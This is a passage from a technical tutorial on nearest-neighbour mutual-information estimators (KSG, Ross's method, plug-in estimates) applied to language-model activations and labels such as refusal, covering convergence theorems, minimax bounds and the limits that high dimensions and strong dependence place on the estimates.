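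| Code for "refused" | KSG estimate (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.291 |
| 10 | 0.187 |

The joint distance is the larger of the activation distance and the distance between the label codes. When the codes are 0.1 apart, every activation distance is larger than that, so the labels never affect which prompts are neighbours. Each radius then includes both labels, and every prompt contributes zero. When the codes are 1 apart, neighbours can tie. The prompts at 4.0 and 5.2 are 0.7 and 0.5 away from the one at 4.7, but both have the other label, so both are exactly 1 away in the joint space, whereas the formula assumes that only one point lies at the radius. When the codes are 10 apart, every nearest neighbour has the same label and the problem disappears.

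Some software rescales the label to unit variance, which makes the gap between its two values depend on the base rate. The gap is 2 for a behaviour that occurs half the time and 3.3 for one that occurs 10% of the time. Activations can easily be farther apart. With 4,096 independent coordinates of unit variance, the activations for two prompts are typically about 90 apart in Euclidean distance, so KSG would return zero even if the activation determined the label.

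### Ross's estimator

Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, avoids the problem by never measuring a distance between labels. For each prompt:

1. Find the k-th nearest prompt with the same label, using activations only, and take its distance as the radius.
2. Count all the other prompts within that radius, whatever their labels, including the neighbour just found. Call this m.
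3. Count the prompts that have this label, including the prompt itself. Call this N_y.

With N prompts in total, the estimate is

I = ψ(N) + ψ(k) − mean[ψ(N_y) + ψ(m)].

The formula comes from writing mutual information as the average of log p(x|y) − log p(x), where p(x|y) is the density of activations among prompts with label y. The Kozachenko–Leonenko argument estimates both logarithms from the same ball around each prompt, with volume V. The ball reaches the k-th neighbour among prompts with the same label, which gives the estimate ψ(k) − ψ(N_y) − log V for log p(x|y). It reaches the m-th neighbour among all prompts, which gives ψ(m) − ψ(N) − log V for log p(x). Subtracting the second estimate from the first cancels log V, so the formula works with any norm. Each prompt contributes roughly the logarithm of k/m divided by N_y/N, which compares how common the label is nearby with how common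 it is overall.

For the eight prompts with k = 1:

| Activation | Label | Radius | m | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Complied | 0.4 | 1 | 0.510 |
| 1.4 | Complied | 0.4 | 1 | 0.510 |
| 2.1 | Complied | 0.7 | 1 | 0.510 |
| 2.9 | Complied | 0.8 | 1 | 0.510 |
| 4.0 | Refused | 1.2 | 3 | −0.407 |
| 4.7 | Complied | 1.8 | 4 | −1.324 |
| 5.2 | Refused | 0.7 | 2 | 0.093 |
| 5.9 | Refused | 0.7 | 1 | 1.093 |

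For the first row, ψ(8) + ψ(1) − ψ(5) − ψ(1) = 2.016 − 1.506 = 0.510. The prompt at 4.7 lowers the estimate most, because the model complied with it but refused the prompts on either side. The average is 0.187 nat, or 0.269 bit, about 28% of the labels' entropy of 0.954 bit. It equals the KSG estimate with codes 10 apart because the two formulas are identical once every neighbour shares the prompt's label.

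The estimate can slightly exceed H(Y), the upper bound on the true value. If the labels were perfectly separated, every m would be 1 and the estimate for the eight prompts would be 0.728 nat, compared with an entropy of 0.662 nat. The excess is roughly the number of distinct labels minus one, divided by 2N, so it is negligible for a few labels and a thousand prompts.

Shuffling the labels among the prompts breaks any link between labels and activations, and the estimate then averages exactly zero over all possible shuffles, provided that no distances tie and every label has more than k prompts. This holds in any number of dimensions, because a shuffled label is equally likely to fall on a prompt's nearest neighbour or its farthest.

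Ross tested the method on one continuous variable and three labels of unequal frequency, using 100 datasets of 400 points and 100 of 10,000 points. The estimates were consistently good for small k, and he recommends k = 3. Binning could do as well only with the right number of points per bin, which at 10,000 points was about 100 for flat-topped distributions and about 600 for Gaussians. A researcher could not tell from the data which number to use.

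A recent use in AI has far fewer samples. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, look for a small set of benchmark questions that predicts a language model's score on the whole benchmark. Each sample is a model, the label is whether it answered a given question correctly, and the continuous variable is its total score. They often have only 30 models, and they reject binning because it needs many more. Of the values of k from 3 to 9, 5 led to the questions that best predicted scores, but this is little evidence of how accurate the mutual information estimates are.

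### Variables that are part discrete and part continuous

Some variables fall between labels and continuous quantities. Many neurons output exactly zero for some prompts and a range of positive numbers for others, and many answers reach the maximum length the software allows. Suppose that a neuron outputs zero on only 100 of 1,000 prompts, and that the answer reaches the maximum length on those same prompts and no others. The two values occur together 10% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent, so each of these prompts should contribute log 10 = 2.30 nats. With k = 3, KSG gives each prompt a radius of zero and a contribution of 8.98 nats. Including points exactly at that radius in the neighbour counts changes the contribution to −1.38 nats.

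Gao and colleagues, three of whom also wrote the 2016 analysis of KSG, fix this by letting k vary. If the k-th neighbour is at distance zero, they replace k with the number of other samples that have exactly the same pair of values. Otherwise they leave it alone. Writing k′ for the result, each sample contributes

ψ(k′) + log N − log(nx + 1) − log(ny + 1),

where nx and ny include points on the edge. In the example k′ is 99 and the contribution is 2.29 nats.

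They prove that the average estimate converges to the true value under three conditions. k must grow without limit as N grows, but slowly enough that k log N/N goes to zero; only finitely many pairs of values may have positive probability; and the average size of the log density ratio must be finite. If (k log N)²/N also goes to zero, the variance of the estimate goes to zero too. In a simulation that mixed a Gaussian distribution with four repeated points, theirs was the only estimator tested whose error shrank with more samples.

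The requirement that k grow matters in practice. On the eight prompts, with k = 1 and codes 10 apart, their formula gives −0.86 nat, because the digamma function and the logarithm differ greatly at small counts. Popescu, Gerhardus and Runge (2023), in *Non-parametric Conditional Independence Testing for Mixed Continuous-Categorical Variables*, call combining the two functions ad hoc but say the proof ultimately justifies it.

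Mesner and Shalizi handle ties more generally. Purely discrete data can have several points at the same nonzero distance, so they set k′ to the number of points at or within the radius, whether or not the radius is zero. If k′ exceeds k, they treat the point as discrete and use logarithms throughout. Otherwise they use digamma functions. They prove that the bias vanishes if k grows while k/N shrinks, the density ratio is bounded, and the repeated values are countable and don't fill any region. They prove separately that the variance vanishes. The density ratio is always bounded for a label, because it equals P(y|x)/P(y), which cannot exceed 1/P(y). For a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, this limit is 100.

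However, their method still needs a distance between labels, which they set to 1 for any two that differ. Popescu and colleagues point out that the estimate therefore depends on the scale of the continuous variables. If those variables run from 0 to 1, no two samples can be more than 1 apart. When a label has k or fewer examples, the radius around each of them is then 1, which includes the whole dataset, so they contribute nothing to the estimate. With k = 7, the value in Mesner and Shalizi's simulations, seven refusals among 1,000 prompts would contribute nothing. Popescu and colleagues make the distance between different labels infinite, which restricts each sample's neighbours to its own label, as Ross's method does. They also choose k based on the size of the smallest category.

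For a simple label and an activation with no repeated values, the added complexity improves little on Ross's estimator. But no method is best for every kind of data. In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) compared nearest-neighbour estimators with two families of neural estimators and found that each family beat the others in some settings.

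### Label fractions among the neighbours

The plug-in method is simpler and estimates H(Y|X) directly. For each prompt, it finds the k nearest activations, regardless of label, and uses the fraction whose prompts the model refused as the probability of refusal. It then averages the entropy of that probability over all prompts and subtracts the average from H(Y).

With k = 3, the method gives 0.495 bit for the eight prompts, nearly twice Ross's estimate. The result is higher because a few neighbours often agree by chance, and the method then puts the remaining uncertainty at zero. For example, the model refused all three nearest neighbours of the prompt at 4.7, so the method puts the probability of refusal there at 1, although the model complied with that prompt.

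Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) used the plug-in method in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*. Sun (2026) reprints the study as a chapter of the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. They gave five language models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters passages that contradicted what the models had memorised, such as a claim that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara. The behaviour label was whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. The other variable was the five highest scores in the passage from a highlight explanation, which scores each word or word fragment of the input by its importance to the answer. They used k = 5 and at most 2,000 examples per dataset for short passages and 1,000 for long ones.

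Scores from removing one token at a time reduced the uncertainty about the label by about 19.8% in half of the combinations of model and dataset. MechLight, the researchers' own method based on a single attention head, reduced it by about 16.5%, and two common methods, one based on gradients and the other on attention, by about 9%. When the prompt contained two contradictory passages and the label indicated which one the model had used, MechLight reduced the uncertainty by 24.9%.

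The formula gives a reduction in entropy even when the labels have nothing to do with the scores. If the labels are evenly split, the average entropy among five neighbours is 0.832 bit, a reduction of 17%. For a label that occurs 10% of the time, the reduction is 33%. Most of the published figures are therefore close to what unrelated features would produce, and the formula alone can't explain a figure as low as 9%. The ranking of the methods is more credible than the percentages, because all the methods were compared using the same labels and the same k. Sun and colleagues warn that the measure is prone to overfitting. They also trained a probe, scored it by how compactly its predictions encode the labels, and found similar trends.

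Raising k to 50 lowers the baseline for balanced labels to about 1.5%, but it blurs any structure smaller than a 50-prompt neighbourhood. Ross's estimator averages zero on shuffled labels, so it has no such baseline.

### Rare behaviours

In a sample of 1,000 prompts, a behaviour with a 1% rate appears about ten times. If the activation separated those ten perfectly from the rest, they would supply 82% of Ross's estimate, so the result depends heavily on which ten the researcher collected. Their nearest same-label neighbours are also likely to be far away, so the balls cover regions where the density varies a lot, and a small cluster of rare cases can go unnoticed.

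Ross's formula needs at least k + 1 examples of each label. The benchmark study used 30 models and k = 5, so a question that only five models answered correctly would have too few correct answers. The scikit-learn implementation lowers k for such labels and discards any sample whose label occurs only once, which slightly changes the set of outputs the estimate covers.

One obvious remedy, collecting equal numbers of refusals and compliances, changes the quantity being estimated. In the earlier table of 1,000 prompts, the coordinate was high for 80% of refusals and 13% of compliances, and it carried 0.140 bit about refusal, which occurred 10% of the time. With the same percentages but equal numbers of each label, it carries 0.353 bit. Ross identifies the balanced quantity as the unweighted Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions of activations differ between labels.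 This is a reasonable quantity to want, but it differs from the reduction in uncertainty at the behaviour's natural rate. Estimating that reduction from a balanced sample requires reweighting the neighbours counted in m as well as the average over prompts.

Balancing by copying the rare examples is worse, because duplicates inflate Ross's estimate just as they inflate KSG's.

### Outputs with many categories

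When the label is the next token, most of the vocabulary never appears in 10,000 prompts, and many tokens appear only once, so the prompts that produce them have no neighbour with the same label. Even the label entropy H(Y) is hard to estimate, because estimates from counted frequencies can be substantially biased when there are many categories, as Mesner and Shalizi note. A researcher can group the tokens into a few classes, such as those that begin a refusal and those that don't. The true mutual information with the class is a lower bound on the true mutual information with the token, by the data processing inequality.

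A language model offers a better option, because it computes the probability of every token before it samples one. Averaging these distributions over the prompts gives the overall distribution of Y, and

I = H(average distribution) − average H(distribution)

is the information that the prompt carries about the next token. The 0.47 bit in the earlier temperature example came from this calculation. The last layer's activation at the final position determines the logits, so the formula gives its mutual information with no neighbour search at all. For any earlier layer at that position, it gives an upper limit.

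Measuring the earlier layer still requires neighbours, but the plug-in method can average their probabilities instead of counting their labels. If every prompt had a 50% chance of refusal, the average would be exactly 50% and the estimate would be zero, instead of the 17% of the entropy that counting labels gives. Some bias remains when the probabilities differ between prompts. For a behaviour that depends on the whole answer, the model doesn't compute a single probability, so the researcher has to sample several answers to each prompt. With five answers, the estimated probability can only be a multiple of 20%, which brings back some of the noise.

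If KSG is given a category's probability as a continuous output, it estimates the activation's information about that probability rather than about the category the model outputs. Suppose the chance of refusal is 50% for half the prompts and 51% for the rest, and the activation reveals which half a prompt belongs to. The activation then carries one bit about the probability of refusal, but only about 0.00007 bit about whether the model will refuse.

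## What the convergence theorems guarantee

KSG treats the density as constant within each neighbourhood. Neighbourhoods shrink as the sample grows, so the resulting error should vanish, but Mesner and Shalizi point out that the 2004 paper does not prove this. Gao and colleagues proved in 2016 that the estimate converges to the true mutual information, and they bounded how slowly a modified version of the estimator converges. Both results are useful for one activation coordinate and one logit, but they guarantee almost nothing for a whole activation at any sample size a researcher could collect.

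### The conditions for consistency

An estimator is consistent if the probability of missing the true value by more than any chosen margin goes to zero as the sample grows. Write dx for the number of coordinates in the activation and dy for the number in the output. Gao and colleagues prove that KSG is consistent if the samples are independent draws from one fixed distribution and four conditions hold:

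1. The joint density f(x,y) has a finite entropy, in the sense that the average size of log f is finite.
2. The conditional densities, of the output given the activation and of the activation given the output, stay below some constant.
3. The joint density is twice continuously differentiable, and its Hessian (the matrix of its second derivatives) is bounded.
4. k is a fixed whole number greater than both dx/dy and dy/dx.

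Finite entropy is a mild requirement. The bound on the Hessian limits how sharply the density can curve. Only curvature causes an error, because with a steady slope the extra probability on one side of a neighbourhood offsets the shortage on the other.

The bound on the conditional densities excludes an output that the activation determines exactly, because the density of the output given the activation would then be an infinitely tall spike. The next section covers that case. Gaussian variables satisfy the first three conditions unless they are perfectly correlated, and the data need not be bounded.

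The independence assumption is easy to violate with language models. Taking 100 token positions from each of 100 prompts gives 10,000 activations but not 10,000 independent samples, because positions in the same prompt share its text. The theorem also assumes a joint density, so it applies to logits and embeddings but not to behaviour labels. The results for mixed data in the previous section apply to those labels.

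The consistency theorem holds for a fixed distribution as N grows without limit, and it does not give a sample size at which the estimate becomes accurate. Zhao and Lai (2018), in *Analysis of KNN Information Estimators for Smooth Distributions*, note that convergence under these conditions can be arbitrarily slow, especially for distributions with heavy tails.

### The condition on k

For one activation coordinate and one logit, k = 2 is large enough, but 4,096 coordinates and one logit require k to be at least 4,097. With one logit, the common choice of k = 3 is large enough only if the activation has one or two coordinates. The condition depends on the ratio of the dimensions, so k can be smaller if the output has more coordinates. For a 4,096-coordinate activation and a 1,024-coordinate output embedding, k = 5 is enough.

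The condition comes from how the proof handles the marginal entropies. KSG's estimate of h(X) is an average of N log-density estimates, one per sample, and the proof requires every one to be accurate. An estimate can be inaccurate if the radius is so small that very few other activations fall within it.

A radius of order N^(−1/dx) around an activation contains about one other activation on average. Because the conditional density is bounded, only a small share of the samples with activations that close also have outputs that close, so the expected number of joint neighbours within this radius is of order N^(−dy/dx). The k-th joint neighbour is within the radius only if at least k samples are, which has a probability of order N^(−k·dy/dx). Summing this over the N samples gives N^(1 − k·dy/dx), which goes to zero only if k > dx/dy. Exchanging the roles of activation and output gives the other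 half of the condition, k > dy/dx.

With 4,096 coordinates and one logit, each unit of k contributes a factor of N^(−1/4096), or 0.998 at 10,000 prompts. It takes more than 4,096 such factors to outweigh N, so k must be at least 4,097. Each neighbourhood would then contain 41% of the data, too much to expect the density to be constant across it.

The condition probably comes from the proof rather than the estimator. KSG averages over samples, so a few inaccurate ones have little effect, and requiring every sample to be accurate is stricter than necessary. Zhao and Lai bound the average error directly, under stronger assumptions about the density, and need only k > 1. An estimate with k = 3 is therefore not invalid merely because the activation has thousands of coordinates. The rate at which the error shrinks is a more serious problem.

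### How the error shrinks

Gao and colleagues prove their rate for a truncated KSG. If a sample's k-th neighbour is farther away than

((log N)^(1+δ) / N)^(1/(dx+dy)),

where δ is any small positive number, that sample contributes zero to the average. They keep the condition on k and add several others. The joint and marginal densities must be bounded. The density may have edges where its smoothness fails, as a uniform distribution does, but the edges must have a finite surface area. Low-density regions must also be extremely rare, which they express as

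∫ f exp(−b f) ≤ C exp(−C₀ b) for every b > 1.

The factor exp(−b f) is near one where the density f is far below 1/b and near zero where f is far above it. The integral is therefore roughly the probability that a sample falls where the density is below 1/b, and this probability has to shrink exponentially as b increases. Zhao and Lai show that this happens only if the density stays above a positive constant wherever samples occur, which also confines the data to a bounded region. Uniform and truncated Gaussian distributions meet this condition, but ordinary Gaussians, which were the main test of the estimator in 2004, do not.

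Under these conditions, and ignoring powers of log N, the bias is at most of order N^(−1/(dx+dy)) and the variance at most of order 1/N.

The exponent in the bias comes from the geometry of neighbourhoods, which is easiest to follow for the entropy of a single variable with d coordinates. Three kinds of error arise:

- **Curvature.** In the interior, the average density of a ball of radius r differs from the density at its centre by an amount of order r². A ball that contains k of N samples has a radius of order N^(−1/d), so this error is of order N^(−2/d).
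- **Edges.** Near an edge, part of the ball is empty, so the density estimate is too low by a large fraction, however small the ball. Only samples within about one radius of the edge suffer from this, and their share is of order N^(−1/d). This shrinks more slowly than the curvature error and so determines the final rate.
- **Thin tails.** Where the density is very low, the k-th neighbour is far away and the approximation can fail badly. Truncation limits the damage, and the condition on low-density regions keeps the error that truncation introduces small.

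Gao and colleagues identify a mistake in an earlier analysis by other researchers, which put the curvature error at r^(2d) instead of r². With r of order N^(−1/d), an error of r^(2d) would shrink as N^(−2) in any number of dimensions, so convergence would not slow down in high dimensions.

They also give an example of why the edges need a finite area. Samples are drawn uniformly from a rectangle of length ℓ and width 1/ℓ. The rectangle's area is one, so the entropy is zero for every ℓ. But if the rectangle is long enough, the samples lie nearly along a line, far from their neighbours. With 1,000 samples, k = 1 and a rectangle 1,000 long and 0.001 wide, the Kozachenko–Leonenko formula gives about 6.3 nats instead of zero. More samples would reduce the error, but for any number of samples, a long enough rectangle makes it large again.

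### What the rate means for activations

If the bias bound is proportional to N^(−1/D), where D = dx + dy, halving the bound takes 2ᴰ times as much data. The table applies this to one logit paired with one, ten, or 4,096 coordinates.

| Total dimension D | Side of a cube holding 3 of 10,000 samples | Data needed to halve N^(−1/D) | Sample size at which the full bound starts to fall |
|---|---|---|---|
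| 2 | 0.017 | 4 times | about 20 |
| 11 | 0.48 | 2,048 times | about 160,000 |
| 4,097 | 0.998 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁷, or about 10¹²³³ times | about 10¹⁷⁸⁰ |

The cube sizes are for samples spread evenly over a unit cube. In two dimensions, the neighbourhood containing three of 10,000 samples is a small square, and about 3% of samples are close enough to an edge for their square to stick out. In 11 dimensions, the neighbourhood is nearly half as wide as the unit cube, and it sticks out for 99.9% of samples. In 4,097 dimensions, it is almost as wide as the unit cube.

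The last column includes the logarithmic factor in the full bound on the bias, which is log N raised to a power slightly greater than one. At first this factor grows faster than N^(1/D), so in 11 dimensions the bound rises with the number of samples until there are about 160,000. In 4,097 dimensions, N^(−1/D) alone falls by only 0.7% between one sample and a trillion.

The logarithms in the variance bound are raised to a power slightly above 2k + 2, which also weakens the bound. With k = 4,097, that power exceeds 8,000, and the bound stays above one until N has about 40,000 digits. Zhao and Lai give a much tighter bound, of order (log N)²/N, for any pair of variables with a joint density.

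Dimension therefore appears in the exponent for the bias but not in the exponent for the variance, though it can still affect the variance through the constant. In Zhao and Lai's proof for entropy, the constant includes the number of narrow cones needed to cover the space, which grows exponentially with the dimension. But the different exponents suggest that, as the number of prompts grows, estimates from separate samples may agree closely and still all be wrong by a similar amount.

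All these rates are upper bounds, with unknown constants that depend on the dimension and the density. At 4,097 dimensions, they do not establish whether an estimate is accurate. For example, if the activation and the logit are independent, the estimate may be close to the correct value of zero even when the bound is large.

### Why the bounds don't explain KSG's advantage

The same bounds apply to estimating the three entropies separately, so they can't explain why KSG is usually more accurate. Gao and colleagues argue that KSG's errors in the joint and marginal entropies cancel better because they are more closely correlated. With 1,024 uniform samples, the correlation was 0.93 for KSG and 0.13 for separate estimation. With 4,096, the figures were still 0.91 and 0.09. For 4,096 Gaussian samples, they were 0.67 and 0.37.

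They suspect that this cancellation reduces the constant in front of the rate without changing the exponent, but they have not proved it. If they are right, the practical advantage comes from the constant, whose value the theorem does not specify.

Two of their other experiments also show that the rates are a poor guide to accuracy at ordinary sample sizes. In the first, they tested bias-improved KSG, a variant they designed that measures joint distances with the Euclidean norm and replaces the digamma function of each marginal count with a logarithm. It has the same proven rate as KSG, but on 100 Gaussian samples with a correlation of 0.9 and k = 1, its bias was 0.010 nat, compared with 0.024 for KSG. In the second, they estimated the entropy of six independent variables from 100 to 3,000 samples. The nearest-neighbour method was more accurate than methods based on kernel density estimates,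 which smooth the data to reconstruct the density, even though those methods have better theoretical rates.

### Smooth densities without edges

Zhao and Lai study densities without edges, which might allow a faster rate because edges determine Gao and colleagues' rate. They require the Hessian to be bounded everywhere, so the density must fall smoothly to zero instead of jumping at an edge. They also relax the condition on low-density regions. The integral of f exp(−b f) need only shrink in proportion to 1/b, which allows data that extend to infinity. Gaussian data satisfy this condition in up to two dimensions, and in higher dimensions the same exponents hold to within an arbitrarily small amount.

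The convergence theorem covers KSG without truncation, which is how people use it in practice. The entropy estimator does need truncation, as a counterexample proves. Cutting a density into infinitely many pieces and moving them far apart leaves its entropy unchanged, but a sample that is alone in its piece then has an enormous nearest-neighbour distance, and the logarithm of that distance can dominate the average. In KSG the distances cancel and only counts remain, so an unusual sample can change the estimate by at most about (log N)/N.

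For fixed k > 1, the bias of KSG is at most of the order of

N^(−2/(dx+dy+2)) log N + N^(−min(dx,dy)/(dx+dy)).

The term with the logarithm comes from curvature and low-density regions. The other term arises because the k joint neighbours are always counted in nx and ny, which distorts the marginal density estimates unless those neighbours are a small share of the counts. In the activation space, that share shrinks as N^(−dy/(dx+dy)).

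For 4,096 coordinates and one logit, the bound shrinks as N^(−1/4097), the same rate as before, so removing the edges doesn't help. Adding a second logit improves the bound because the curvature part then determines the rate. Halving the bound then takes about 2²⁰⁵⁰ times as much data (ignoring the logarithm), which is still impossible, but the improvement shows that pairing a very long vector with a single number creates a separate difficulty.

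Heavy tails slow convergence further. If the theorem's only assumption about the tails is that the variances are finite, including the variance of the output given the activation, then halving the bound for ten coordinates and one logit takes about five trillion times as much data, instead of 2,048 times.

Zhao and Lai compared their rates with simulations on Gaussian variables in which every pair had a correlation of 0.6, using k = 3 and between 100 and 100,000 samples. With one coordinate on each side, the bias shrank as N^(−0.50), exactly as predicted. With one coordinate against two, it shrank as N^(−0.35), where the predicted exponent was −0.33, and with one against three, as N^(−0.27), where the prediction was −0.25. The bound describes the estimator's behaviour well in these cases, but it is not always so accurate. In the 2004 simulations, at a correlation of 0.9, the bias eventually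 shrank as N^(−0.85). Jiao, Gao and Han (2017), in *The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal*, also suspect that the 2016 bound for KSG is not the best possible.

Zhao and Lai also simulated the entropy estimator on Gaussian data, and their results complicate the practice of checking whether an estimate drifts as the sample grows. In four or more dimensions, the bias first increased with the sample size and later decreased. They explain that errors near the centre of the distribution and errors in its tails have opposite signs and partly cancel in small samples. The errors near the centre disappear sooner, so they stop offsetting the tail errors. In six dimensions, Zhao and Lai measured the rate of decline only from 100,000 samples upward. KSG's own bias fell steadily in their tests, but these went no higher than four dimensions in total.

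### What no estimator can escape

A better estimator might improve on these rates, but minimax lower bounds limit by how much. An estimator's worst-case error is its largest error over a given class of densities, and the minimax error is the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can achieve. A lower bound on the minimax error therefore applies to the worst-case error of every method, including neural networks.

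Gao and colleagues prove such a bound for entropy by constructing densities that are hard to tell apart. They start with a uniform density on a unit cube in d dimensions, divide each side into m parts, and add a small ripple with a random sign to each of the mᵈ cells. The ripples lower the entropy by an amount of order m^(−4). Detecting them requires several samples in the same cell, and with fewer than about m^((d+8)/2) samples this happens too rarely to distinguish the rippled density from the uniform one. No estimator can then be accurate for both densities. Choosing the smallest m for which N samples cannot distinguish them gives a typical error of at least order N^(−8/(d+8)), or N^(−1/2) if that is larger.

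*Analysis of k-Nearest Neighbor Distances with Application to Entropy Estimation* (2016) attributes the general result on this rate, for densities of any smoothness, to Birgé and Massart in 1995. According to Jiao and colleagues, the rate is achievable if the density stays above a positive constant.

Entropy is harder to estimate when the density comes close to zero. For such densities with bounded second derivatives, Zhao and Lai give a minimax error of order N^(−2/(d+2)), up to logarithms, as do Jiao and colleagues. The nearest-neighbour entropy estimator nearly achieves this error with a fixed k. Zhao and Lai prove this for a truncated version of the estimator. Jiao and colleagues prove it for the untruncated version on a cube whose opposite faces are joined, which removes the edges. They also show that the estimator adapts to rougher densities without prior knowledge of how rough they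 are.

| Data needed to halve the minimax error in entropy | 11 dimensions | 4,097 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Density stays above a positive constant | about 5 times | about 10¹⁵⁴ times |
| Density can approach zero | about 90 times | about 10⁶¹⁷ times |

In 11 dimensions, the difficulty of estimating mutual information depends heavily on the density, and a method designed for densities that stay away from zero could need far less data than the nearest-neighbour bounds suggest. In 4,097 dimensions, no method is accurate in the worst case, even if the density stays away from zero.

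Stronger smoothness would help in principle. For densities that have roughly s bounded derivatives and stay above a positive constant, the general rate is N^(−4s/(4s+d)). This reaches the usual N^(−1/2) once s is at least d/4, which for 4,097 dimensions means more than 1,000 derivatives. There is no reason to expect activation densities to be that smooth, and nearest-neighbour estimators couldn't benefit if they were. Jiao and colleagues explain that the estimator weights all points inside the ball equally, and that such methods gain nothing from smoothness beyond two derivatives.

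These lower bounds concern entropy, and none of the four analyses proves one for mutual information. A similar bound seems likely for some classes of distribution, because estimating mutual information would amount to estimating joint entropy if a researcher already knew the separate distributions of the activation and the output. But the proofs rely on distributions with ripples in every part of the space, and the relationship between an activation and a logit may be much simpler. If the logit depends only on the activation's position along one direction, the problem is two-dimensional for an estimator that is given this direction, and halving the error bound takes four times as much data.

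## When the activation determines the output

The theorem that KSG converges to the true mutual information does not cover outputs that the activation determines exactly. In language models, the activation often does determine the output, or nearly does, because the network computes its logits from its activations. For a continuous output such as a logit, the true mutual information is then infinite or very large, and the number of samples limits how large an estimate KSG can return. For a category such as refusal, the true value is finite but is the same at nearly every layer, so a rise in the estimate from one layer to the next must have a cause other than a rise in the true value.

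### Information without limit

*Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables* (Shuyang Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2014) gives an example in which X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus noise spread evenly over an interval of width η. (A different Gao proved the convergence theorems.) As η shrinks, the mutual information approaches log(1/η), which is about 10 bits for a width of 0.001 and about 20 for 0.000001. Each halving of η adds about one bit, so without noise the mutual information is infinite. It is also infinite for any continuously distributed output that a network computes from its activation without noise.

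On a computer, the true mutual information is finite because a stored logit can take only finitely many values. If the activation determines the logit, the mutual information equals the entropy of the stored logit. The bfloat16 format has only 128 values from 8 up to 16, so logits in that range have at most 7 bits of entropy. In 32-bit floating point, the limit for the same range is 23 bits. Changing the number format can therefore change the true mutual information by many bits while barely changing the network's behaviour.

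### The largest estimate KSG can return

Each sample contributes ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(nx + 1) − ψ(ny + 1) to the KSG average, so the contribution is largest when the two counts are smallest. The counts have a minimum. The first k − 1 neighbours in the joint space are closer than the radius in both activation and output, so both counts include them. The k-th neighbour lies exactly at the radius in one of the two spaces and closer in the other, so one count includes it. The smallest possible counts are therefore k − 1 and k, and no sample can contribute more than

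ψ(k) + ψ(N) − ψ(k) − ψ(k + 1) = ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1).

The estimate is an average of these contributions, so it has the same ceiling. With 8,000 samples and k = 5, the ceiling is 8.987 − 1.706 = 7.281 nats, or about 10.5 bits. In the earlier worked example with five pairs, the ceiling is 1.08 nats, about half the mutual information of a Gaussian distribution with the same correlation.

The ceiling does not depend on the number of coordinates. Doubling the sample raises it by one bit, and lowering k from 5 to 1 raises it by 1.9 bits. The second version of KSG has the same ceiling. In the example with uniform noise, the true mutual information is 20 bits when the noise has width 0.000001 and 30 bits when it has width 0.000000001, but KSG cannot return more than 10.5 bits for either from 8,000 samples. An estimate close to the ceiling is therefore good evidence that the dependence is strong, but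 it gives almost no indication of how strong.

### Why strong dependence needs so many samples

Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan turn the ceiling into a minimum sample size. If the true mutual information is I nats, a KSG estimate can be within ε of it only if

N ≥ C exp(I − ε) + 1,

where C depends only on k and equals 1 for k = 1. They prove this for the second version of KSG, and a similar bound for estimating the entropies separately. For a true value of 20 bits and an error of 0.1 nat, the formula requires about 950,000 samples. For 30 bits it requires about 970 million. These are minimum requirements, and in their simulations with uniform noise the number of samples actually needed was larger, though it grew at the same exponential rate.

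A stronger relationship is harder to measure because KSG assumes that density is constant within each neighbourhood. When Y is nearly a function of X, the samples lie in a thin band, and a square that contains k of them is mostly empty. KSG spreads the probability over the whole square, so it underestimates the joint density and therefore the mutual information. The approximation becomes reasonable only when the squares are small compared with the width of the band. The dependence is still easy to detect, since even a badly low estimate is far above zero.

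### Correcting for the shape of the neighbourhood

Their remedy is to measure the band. For each sample, the local non-uniformity correction takes the k nearest neighbours and finds the directions in which they vary, using principal component analysis. It then fits a rotated box along those directions. If the rotated box has volume V̄ and KSG's own rectangle has volume V, the corrected estimate is

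I_LNC = I_KSG − mean[log(V̄/V)].

Suppose the rectangle is a square of side 0.1 and the neighbours lie along its diagonal in a band 0.001 wide. The rotated box has an area of about 0.00014, compared with 0.01 for the square, so the correction adds 4.3 nats for that sample. A few points drawn from a uniform density also fit inside a rotated box smaller than the rectangle by chance, so correcting every sample would inflate the estimate. The method therefore applies the correction only where V̄/V falls below a threshold that depends on k and the number of dimensions.

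With 5,000 samples and k = 5, the corrected estimate for noisy functions of one variable kept rising as the noise shrank, while the KSG estimate levelled off. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan expect the corrected estimator to be consistent whenever KSG is, given a suitable threshold, but they leave the proof to future work. The correction assumes that the relationship is nearly straight within each neighbourhood, instead of assuming that the density is constant.

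The correction cannot be used on whole activations. Five neighbours vary in at most five directions around a sample, so in any larger space the rotated box has no width in the remaining directions. Its volume is therefore zero, which makes the correction infinite. With 4,096 activation coordinates and one logit, the number of neighbours, k, would have to be at least 4,097.

### Large errors below the ceiling

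The ceiling limits what KSG can return but does not determine its error when the true value is lower. Gorle and Weissman (2026), in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation*, calculate that error for one family of distributions. Their X has p independent Gaussian coordinates, and Y is a slightly shrunken copy of X with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate. If the difference between X and Y has variance δ in each coordinate, the mutual information is exactly (p/2) log(1/δ). The noise shrinks as the sample grows, whereas the convergence theorems assume a fixed distribution.

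The error depends on the quantity

u = N · exp(−I),

with I in nats, which compares the sample size with the exponential of the true information. It also has a geometric meaning. The noise has a width of about √δ and neighbouring samples are about N^(−1/p) apart, and the ratio of these two lengths is u^(1/p). What happens depends on where u goes as N grows:

- **u shrinks to zero.** The noise is much narrower than the gaps between samples. In a typical neighbourhood the counts take their smallest possible values, k − 1 and k, and the estimate grows like log N whatever the true value. If the true information is twice log N, KSG returns about half of it.
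- **u settles at a positive number.** The noise and the gaps are of similar size. The scatter between samples vanishes, but the error converges to a fixed bias that depends on u, p and k.
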